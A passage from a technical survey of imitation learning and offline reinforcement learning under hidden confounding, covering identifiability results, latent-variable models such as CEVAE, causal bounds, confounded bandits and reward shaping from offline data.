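When deployed, the imitator updates its belief about the confounder after every step and copies the expert that matches that belief. In the bandit, with episodes of 100 pulls, the trained imitator closely matched the interventional policy, while an ordinary clone matched the flawed policy.

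The researchers also ran experiments on three simulated control tasks. In one, a lander's controls for the left and right engines might be swapped, and only the expert knows whether they are. In the others, a running robot has a hidden target speed, and a four-legged robot has a hidden goal. The ordinary clone did much worse than an imitator trained with knowledge of the latent variable. The new method matched DAgger in two of the tasks and came close in the third. DAgger asks the expert what to do in the situations the imitator encounters. GAIL beat the clone only in the lander task and never matched the new method.

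These tests used an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations, so they don't show how much data the method needs. The method also relies on the environment responding differently for different values of u, so exploration would not reveal a u that influenced only the expert's preferences.

### The theorem for demonstrations alone

Vuorio and colleagues also prove that the interventional policy is identifiable without any exploration, under three strong assumptions:

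- The latent variable keeps the same value throughout each demonstration, and the expert's policy depends only on this value and the current state.
- Every combination of state and action occurs infinitely often in every demonstration, a condition called recurrence.
- There are infinitely many demonstrations, each infinitely long.

The proof works because a variable that never changes within a demonstration cannot confound anything inside it. Counting what happens in one demonstration therefore reveals exactly how the environment responds, and what the expert does, for that demonstration's value of u. The deployed imitator can then compare its own experience with every demonstration and give most weight to those where the environment responded the same way.

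This does not contradict the impossibility theorem of Ruan and colleagues, which concerns a confounder that takes a new value at every step. The imitator also starts out worse than the expert. Its first pull in the bandit finds the special arm 20% of the time, compared with the expert's 60%, and it catches up only as evidence accumulates. In a task where the first mistake is fatal, it may fail before it catches up.

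Requiring recurrence excludes much of the behavior people want to imitate. A trajectory that ends in a crash or a discharge from hospital is not recurrent. A trajectory from a driver who always brakes in some state is not recurrent either, because it never shows what happens there without braking. Vuorio and colleagues describe a practical offline algorithm that first fits a joint model of the environment and the expert. It then uses the environment part of this model to generate artificial trajectories, with actions that don't depend on u, and trains a second encoder on them. They expect the offline version to be harder in practice, and their experiments use the version with exploration.

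### Why a good fit certifies nothing

For the coin record with q = 0.8, the confounded model and the model with no confounder both assign an average log-probability of −1.19 per round, the highest any model can achieve. Fit therefore can't be used to choose between them, even though the value of "always 1" is 0.5 under the confounded model and 0.8 under the other. With no limits on the latent variable, for every value in the no-assumption interval there is a model that fits equally well and gives "always 1" that value.

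Training still returns a single answer, probably 0.8 for this record. A model that includes u but ignores it already fits the record perfectly, and its encoder can return the prior, which makes the divergence penalty zero.

The best-known critique concerns "multi-cause" methods, which try to recover a confounder from the correlations among many actions, such as several drugs given to the same patient. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) gives two counterexamples. In the first, all relationships are linear and all noise is Gaussian. The actions do not determine the scale of the confounder, and changing the scale changes the estimated effects. In the paper's numerical example, the data are equally consistent with effects of the opposite sign and with effects nearly twice as large as the true ones. Adding more actions does not narrow the range in relative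 terms.

The second counterexample is more favorable to the methods, because the confounder is binary and the data fully determine how common each of its values is and how it influences the actions. The actions' effect on the outcome is still not identifiable, because the data do not determine how the confounder and the outcome are related among cases with the same actions. D'Amour proves more generally that, unless the analyst restricts the form of the outcome model, the effect is identifiable only if the ordinary recorded average is already correct.

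In the coin game, an analyst who knew exactly how often the expert takes each action for each value of U could still only conclude that action 1 is worth between 0.5 and 0.875. The sensitivity model gave the same interval with Γ = 4, so learning the expert's true propensities perfectly is no better here than knowing the correct limit on them.

The problem remains even when there are enough actions to reveal the confounder exactly. Each combination of actions then occurs with only one value of the confounder, so the data contain no examples of what those actions would do under a different value.

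D'Amour also fitted the binary model to 15,000 data points with a weak penalty that favoured one strength of association over another. Changing the penalty could move the estimate almost anywhere in the range the data allowed. Most machine learning methods include such penalties for unrelated reasons, and users don't generally expect them to determine a causal conclusion.

### When the network has proxies to work with

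The causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE), which Louizos and colleagues introduced in 2017, has more information about the confounder, because the record contains noisy measurements of it. Lu and colleagues cite a theorem about this model as proof that a fitted model can approximately recover the joint distribution of the latent and recorded variables. The theorem states only that the causal estimate is correct if the model recovers that distribution, as Rissanen and Marttinen (2021) point out in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*.

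They then tested when CEVAE gets the right answer with plenty of data. In the simplest case, where everything is linear and Gaussian and there are two independent proxies, they proved that a linear CEVAE with a single latent dimension gives the correct effect, provided that training finds the best fit. Versions with large neural networks and ten latent dimensions also approached the right answer.

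However, a linear model with two latent dimensions sometimes settled on a wrong effect while fitting the data as well as a correct model. This was rare from random starting points, because training usually leaves unnecessary dimensions unused. When the researchers prevented that in a linear model with ten dimensions, the estimates became systematically wrong. A model with a single dimension can also fail if the proxies contain a lot of irrelevant noise, because it uses that dimension to describe the noise.

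The distribution assumed for the latent variable also matters. When the true confounder was binary, CEVAE with its usual Gaussian prior came fairly close to the correct effect but never converged on it. A binary latent variable could give correct estimates, although training sometimes got stuck. The Gaussian result weakens the evidence from the clusters that Lu and colleagues found, since an encoder can separate two groups of episodes while the model still estimates the reward incorrectly.

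The most worrying failure comes from the training objective. Suppose a patient's drug dose equals the severity of the illness plus noise, and the outcome equals the dose plus the severity plus noise. Two laboratory tests each measure severity with independent noise, and severity and each noise term have variance 1. The true effect of one unit of the drug is 1. Ignoring confounding gives an estimate of 1.5, and adjusting for the tests as though they were the severity gives 1.25.

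If the hospital stores each test result twice, the objective also counts it twice. The model can then improve its score by using the latent variables to copy the test results, and Rissanen and Marttinen prove that the estimate moves to the equivalent of 1.25. Halving the weight on the tests restores the correct estimate, but reducing it to zero gives 1.5.

The right weight is obvious when the measurements are exact copies, but real measurements overlap in less obvious ways. In a test the researchers built from data on premature infants, CEVAE again ended up adjusting directly for the proxies, and no weight consistently gave the right answer. In another test, where the proxies were images of handwritten digits, a weight of 0.05 gave almost exactly the correct effect, while 0.1 and 0.01 did not. The researchers could tell which weight worked because they had generated the data and knew the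 true effect, but an analyst with a real record would have no way to choose.

### Structure that restores identification

Defenders of latent-variable models can reply that the coin record is unusually uninformative because each round has its own coin. Suppose instead that the coin stays fixed for an episode of three rounds, and that the expert still picks the rewarded action 80% of the time, independently in each round. Action 1 is then always rewarded in half of the episodes and never rewarded in the other half. The model with no confounder no longer fits, because it predicts many episodes in which action 1 is rewarded in one round and unrewarded in another.

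Each round's action and reward now provide a separate measurement of the same coin. Three such measurements are enough to identify a latent variable with two values, by the same result that D'Amour uses in his second counterexample. His theorem does not apply here because it concerns one outcome that follows all the actions, whereas in the three-round game every action has its own reward, and the model assumes that rewards arise in the same way each time. The value of always choosing action 1 is then identifiable as 0.5 per round.

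Even with this method, the value of action 1 could be anything from 0.5 to 1 if the expert never errs, because the record then contains no use of action 1 in the episodes where that action fails. The analyst also has to know that the coin has two values and does not change during an episode.

Lu and colleagues appeal to repeated measurements of this kind. They cite a proof that such models are identifiable when the latent variables are categorical, but the proof does not cover their own model, which uses normal distributions because they consider this the weaker assumption. They acknowledge that variational autoencoders have no general identifiability result and rely on their experiments instead.

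D'Amour recommends collecting proxies. When he added two suitable proxies to his binary example, the weak penalty had almost no influence on the estimate, although the estimates still varied considerably from sample to sample. With such proxies, the data determine the answer and the network only has to estimate it. A bridge function uses the same information and doesn't require choosing a shape for the latent variable, though estimating it also takes tuning.

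### Bounds from many fitted models

If many models fit equally well, an analyst could train several and use their disagreement to measure what the data don't determine. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) does this by training a set of "compatible world models", each with a different prior and network architecture, that all reproduce the logged data. The variance of an action's value across these models measures the uncertainty due to confounding, and the learner avoids actions with high variance.

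This protects the learner only if the models differ. If every model trained on the coin record ignored its latent variable, they would all give 0.8, and the variance would be zero. According to the paper, the models should agree when there is no confounding, apart from ordinary sampling uncertainty. But for the coin record, a complete set of models would disagree even then, because the unconfounded environment produces the same record as the confounded one.

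The range covered by a set of fitted models can also be too narrow, which is the dangerous kind of error. If each model fits exactly, every value in the range is possible, but values outside it may be possible too.

Searching directly for the extremes is more reliable than sampling models at random. Some researchers train one network to minimize the value and another to maximize it, while requiring both to fit the data. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) warns that such searches can stop at a local optimum, which makes the resulting range too narrow. The paper's method generates varied models that pass checks against the data, but it does not claim to find the full range.

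*Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) trains a network on an objective that combines misfit to the data with the causal effect. Training on this objective can make the effect more extreme by fitting the data slightly worse, so the resulting effect may not be the true bound. The paper adds an extrapolation step to estimate the bounds more accurately. The method is useful mainly because it is general, whereas exact formulas for bounds exist only for certain causal diagrams.

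*Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) avoids a new search for every dataset by training one network in advance on synthetic data from every kind of causal model with discrete observed variables. Given a new dataset, the network returns a distribution over possible effects. With enough data, it assigns nonzero probability to exactly the effects that are consistent with the data. For the coin record, those would be all values from 0.4 to 0.9.

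Only the ends of that distribution are informative about the data. How the probability is spread between 0.4 and 0.9 depends on the synthetic training examples, so a 95% interval would partly reflect how the researchers chose them. A network also only approximates the distribution, and someone has to decide how small a probability counts as zero. Both 2026 methods are for discrete variables, while many imitation tasks involve continuous states and long trajectories.

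## Adding interaction or experimental data

In the coin game, two environments produce the same record, but always choosing action 1 is worth 0.5 in one and 0.8 in the other. An imitator that can play the game and see its rewards could tell the environments apart in a few dozen rounds.

| Extra data | What they settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without seeing rewards | Where actions lead, and how common each context is if the imitator can see it | The reward |
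| Acting and seeing rewards | The value of the policies tried | What the expert saw |
| Asking the expert | Which action the expert would choose | Whether that action is a good one |

An imitator that practises without rewards learns nothing in the coin game, where actions don't lead to any further state. In the shop example, it would soon learn that ordering nothing leads to full shelves 82% of the time, not 10% as in the recorded data. Once it has learned the transitions, only the reward is still confounded, so the CAIL-R program of Ruan and colleagues applies. But such practice is not always enough, since the imitator of Tennenholtz and colleagues also practises without rewards and can still end up with the worst possible policy.

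If the imitator does see rewards, it can choose action 1 in 28 rounds of the coin game and conclude that the value is 0.8 if it earns at least 19 rewards, and 0.5 otherwise. The chance of a wrong conclusion is 4.4% if the true value is 0.5 and 3.9% if it is 0.8. Distinguishing closer values takes far more rounds, such as about 3,000 for 0.5 and 0.53. Every other value between 0.4 and 0.9 is also consistent with the record, and estimating the value to within 0.1 takes about 100 rounds.

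The clinic would need a larger experiment, a randomised trial of about 700 patients, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 40% recovery rate on treatment 0 and a 30% rate on treatment 1. This trial would measure the values directly, whereas the earlier use of trials only gave a lower bound on Γ. A trial does not reveal what the expert saw, so in the original coin game the imitator still earns 0.5 however many rounds it plays.

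### Asking the expert

In DAgger and similar methods, how much the expert's answers help depends on whether the imitator can also see the hidden variable. In the three-state example of Tennenholtz and colleagues it can, so one question in context 1 is enough. The expert's answer, "B", rules out the swapped policy without any rewards. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of seven answers would be right 97% of the time.

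In the coin game, the imitator can't see U, so collecting more of the expert's answers during training would only add more of the same data, half 0s and half 1s. An imitator that asks the expert before every round and copies the answer earns 0.8, but it still needs the expert.

Questions to the expert reveal more when combined with a trial in which the expert states its intended action and a random device then sets the actual one. The trial measures the average reward of an action in the rounds where the expert would have chosen a different one, which is the number missing from the no-assumption bounds. In the coin game, the intended action earns 0.8 and the other action earns 0.2, so the decision is best left to the expert. In the environment where action 1 always earns 1 when the expert would choose 0, replacing an intended 0 with a 1 raises the reward from 0.8 to 1. Bareinboim and colleagues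 describe a similar procedure, counterfactual randomisation, for an agent that takes its own first inclination into account.

With only two actions, combining an ordinary trial with the logged data shows how well each action would have done, on average, in the rounds where the expert chose the other. If the trial puts the value of action 1 at 0.5, and the half of the rounds where the expert chose it contribute 0.4, the other half must contribute 0.1, so action 1 would have averaged 0.2 in those rounds. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) argue in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* that in some confounded bandits a learner needs both experimental and observational quantities to keep its losses low.

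### Offline bounds in online learning

Offline data can help a learner avoid many mistakes, even when it can act and see rewards. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, start from a standard method that estimates the highest plausible value of each action from the rewards so far and picks the action with the largest estimate. They add bounds computed from the offline data. The learner drops an action at the start if its upper bound is below another action's lower bound, and it caps each remaining action's estimate at that action's upper bound.

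They prove how often the learner tries an inferior action in T rounds:

| Offline upper bound of the inferior action | Number of tries |
|---|---|
| Below another action's lower bound | 0 |
| Not that low, but below the best action's true value | At most 4 + 4e · log(log T) |
| At or above the best action's true value | About log(T) / KL, as without the record |

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reward distributions of the inferior and best actions. No-assumption bounds can never rule out an action at the start, but bounds based on Γ sometimes can.

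In one simulation, the two actions had mean rewards of 0.66 and 0.36, but a hidden context made their recorded averages 0.1 and 0.3. The no-assumption upper bound for the worse action was 0.51, below the better action's 0.66. Over 5,000 rounds, the learner with offline bounds lost a total of 0.47 compared with always choosing the better action. A learner that started from scratch lost 17.97, and one that treated the recorded rewards as if it had collected them itself lost 1,499.70. Since each choice of the worse action loses 0.3, these totals correspond to about 2, 60 and 4,999 wrong choices.

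The bounds are not always this useful. In the clinic, the upper bound for treatment 1 is 0.5, above the 0.4 that treatment 0 achieves, so the bound doesn't help the learner. Bareinboim and colleagues also simulated a version in which treatment 1 achieves only 0.1. Its upper bound is then 0.3, and the learner settled on treatment 0 almost immediately.

A false bound can stop a learner from collecting the data that could correct it. For every finite Γ, the sensitivity model gives treatment 0 a recovery rate of zero in the clinic. A learner that relied on this would drop treatment 0, the better treatment, without ever trying it. The no-assumption bounds avoid this risk, apart from sampling error.

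*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2019) extends the approach to treatment plans with several decisions. The learner keeps every model of the environment that fits both its own trials and the offline bounds, then follows the plan with the highest expected outcome under any of them. The usual alternative is a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, which assigns treatments at random at every stage for a fixed number of patients before anyone picks a plan. Its losses grow at a constant rate until the trial ends.

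The bounds for these plans use the patient's whole history, so they remain valid when the confounder persists. In the earlier hospital ward example, they give the correct interval of 0.5 to 1, where the one-step bounds failed. In a two-stage simulation by Bareinboim and colleagues, one inferior plan had an upper bound of 0.628, while the best plan was worth 0.676, and the bounds sped up learning considerably. With other settings, the upper bound was 0.988 and the bounds made no difference.

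### Corrective trajectory sampling

Demonstrations have no rewards, but they can still guide a learner that observes rewards for itself. Tennenholtz and colleagues penalise the imitator for behaving differently from the expert, after allowing for a change in the mix of contexts. The imitator maximises

average reward of π − λ · min over ρ of D(d_π, d_ρ)

Here d_π is the imitator's current occupancy measure, and d_ρ is the occupancy measure the expert would have if the contexts followed the mix ρ. D measures how far apart the two are, and λ weights the penalty.

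The minimum over ρ corrects for the changed mix. Suppose the demonstrations in the three-state example had a 70/30 mix of contexts 1 and 2, and today's mix is 30/70. The expert's policy would now go to B in 30% of episodes instead of 70%, so comparing it with the raw record would penalize it. The imitator could reduce that penalty by sometimes going to B when only C gives a reward. With the correction, the expert's policy has no penalty, because ρ can be today's mix. It also has the highest reward, so it solves the problem. This requires every context that occurs today to have occurred in the demonstrations.

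The demonstrations don't show the contexts, but each trajectory has only one, so the imitator can reweight whole trajectories instead. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect the states and actions that it produces.
2. Try several random sets of weights for the expert's trajectories, and keep the set that best matches the imitator's behaviour.
3. Train a network to score how far each state and action departs from the reweighted demonstrations.
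4. Improve the policy, using the reward minus λ times this score.

Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that a version of the algorithm gets within ε of the best possible objective value after a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the error can take 16 times as many samples. They don't prove that the demonstrations speed up learning, and in the three-state example the demonstrations wouldn't. The penalty only discourages behaviour that no weighting of the expert's trajectories could produce. In that example the agent goes to B or C and stays there, so each deterministic policy, including the swapped one, matches some weighting of those trajectories.

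In the experiments, simulated robots feed, bathe or dress disabled patients or help them drink. The context includes the patient's size, impairment and preferences, such as how much pressure the robot should apply. Tennenholtz and colleagues shifted the mix of patients in the demonstrations by a small or large amount (0.3 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and averaged the results over five runs. In all four tasks, learners that used the demonstrations found better policies than a learner that did not, whether or not they corrected for the shift. The shift strongly affected feeding, drinking and dressing, and the researchers conclude that correcting for it may improve performance significantly.

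The test probably favours demonstrations, because the researchers trained the expert with frequent, informative rewards but gave the learners only sparse ones. The learners could therefore get some of the benefit of the expert's better rewards through its demonstrations. Demonstrations would probably help less if the learners had equally informative rewards.

### Turning offline bounds into shaping rewards

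A robot learning to walk may need a very large number of attempts before its rewards tell it much. Reward shaping speeds this up by adding a bonus for moving to a promising state:

new reward = reward + discount factor · φ(next state) − φ(current state)

The potential φ estimates how promising a state is. When we sum the discounted bonuses over a whole task, everything cancels except φ of the first state, which the policy can't influence. Shaping therefore leaves the best policy unchanged even when φ is badly wrong.

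Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use an upper bound on the best achievable value of each state as the potential. They compute it from confounded logged data, with b as the highest possible reward:

V(s) = max over x of { P(x | s) · [ R̃(s, x) + discount factor · average V of the recorded next states ]
+ (1 − P(x | s)) · [ b + discount factor · highest V of any state ] }

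This is the earlier multi-step worst-case calculation with the best case in place of the worst. Robot movements are continuous, so P(x | s) would be zero for every exact action, and Juliani and colleagues replace it with a probability density. They also use the best predicted nearby state instead of the best state anywhere. The neural network's output is therefore not a guaranteed upper bound, but an error can only slow learning, not change which policy is best.

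They tested the method on six simulated tasks, four with walking or hopping robots and two with a robotic hand. They created 18 settings by hiding different sensor readings from the learner. The table shows scores relative to a learner without shaping. The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Method | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 1.00 | 1.00 |
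| Shaping from offline values that ignore confounding | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Shaping from a reward learned by inverse reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Learner with memory, no shaping | 1.93 | 0.88 |
| Shaping from causal upper bounds | 1.29 | 1.09 |

The new method did better than no shaping in 15 of the 18 settings, though by less than 1% in three of them. One setting accounts for about half of the average gain, and without it the mean falls from 1.29 to 1.14. When a hopping robot couldn't sense its thigh angle, shaping raised the best score from 1,450 to 2,762, with standard deviations of about 1,100 and 800 over five runs. When the robot lacked all four of its angle readings, shaping made no difference.

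The theory assumes a new confounder at each step, but a joint angle carries over from one moment to the next. This may be why the learner with memory, which can infer missing readings from the past, did best in all three settings with a running robot. In one, it scored 7,957, compared with 2,055 for causal shaping. The learner with memory did poorly on several of the more complex robots.

### Correcting a large record with a small trial

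A trial may be too small to evaluate an action in every state, while a large confounded record covers them all. In 2018, Kallus, Puli and Shalit proposed a way to combine the two. The analyst uses the record to estimate the difference between two actions as if there were no confounding, then uses the trial to measure the error in that estimate and fits a simple function to the error. Subtracting this function corrects the estimate in every state, including those the trial didn't cover.

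Suppose the advantage of braking over not braking, as estimated from the record, is 0.30 at 30 km/h, 0.34 at 50 km/h and 0.50 at 110 km/h. Engineers can run the trial safely only at the two lower speeds, where they find advantages of 0.20 and 0.22. The estimates from the record are therefore too high by 0.10 at 30 km/h and 0.12 at 50 km/h. If the error keeps growing linearly with speed, it reaches 0.18 at 110 km/h, and the corrected advantage there is 0.32. If it instead stays at 0.12 above 50 km/h, the corrected advantage is 0.38. Engineers can't tell from the trial which assumption is right at 110 km/h, so the method replaces an assumption about the confounder with one about the shape of its bias.

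Bareinboim and colleagues point to a growing literature on combining trial data with observational data. They note that this work uses existing experimental data, whereas their own learner chooses which experiments to run.

### When experiments are unsafe or too narrow

Optimistic learners are poorly suited to dangerous tasks. Under the no-assumption bounds, the actions that the expert avoided have the highest upper bounds, so the learner tries them early. If a driver always brakes when the gap falls below five metres, the upper bound for not braking there is the maximum reward. A maximin policy would avoid that action and so never learn anything about it. Engineers can let the learner explore in a simulator, but the simulator has to reproduce the effects of the hidden variable.

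Estimating the rate of rare accidents also takes far more data than estimating average rewards. The 28 rounds needed to distinguish 0.5 from 0.8 would almost certainly not include a crash that happens once in 10,000 rounds. To establish with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below one in 10,000, the imitator would need about 30,000 rounds without a crash.

In medicine, it's sometimes acceptable to randomise a recommendation but not the treatment itself. Zhang and Bareinboim's 2017 paper covers this design when the recommendation affects the outcome only through the treatment. In their simulation, the bounds were 0.48 to 0.61 for one action and 0.70 to 0.83 for the other, so the learner dropped the worse action before its first round. A learner without these bounds lost 25.94 over 5,000 rounds.

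The reverse doesn't work. A trial that controls whether patients take a drug doesn't show a hospital whether to prescribe it, because the trial doesn't reveal who would follow the prescription. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that, in this case, when each variable has two possible values, the bounds are the same whether or not the hospital prescribes the drug.

A trial's averages also depend on who took part. If a drug cures robust patients but not frail ones, the recovery rate would be 50% in a trial where half the patients are robust, but 20% in a hospital where a fifth are. The hospital couldn't predict its rate from records that omit frailty.
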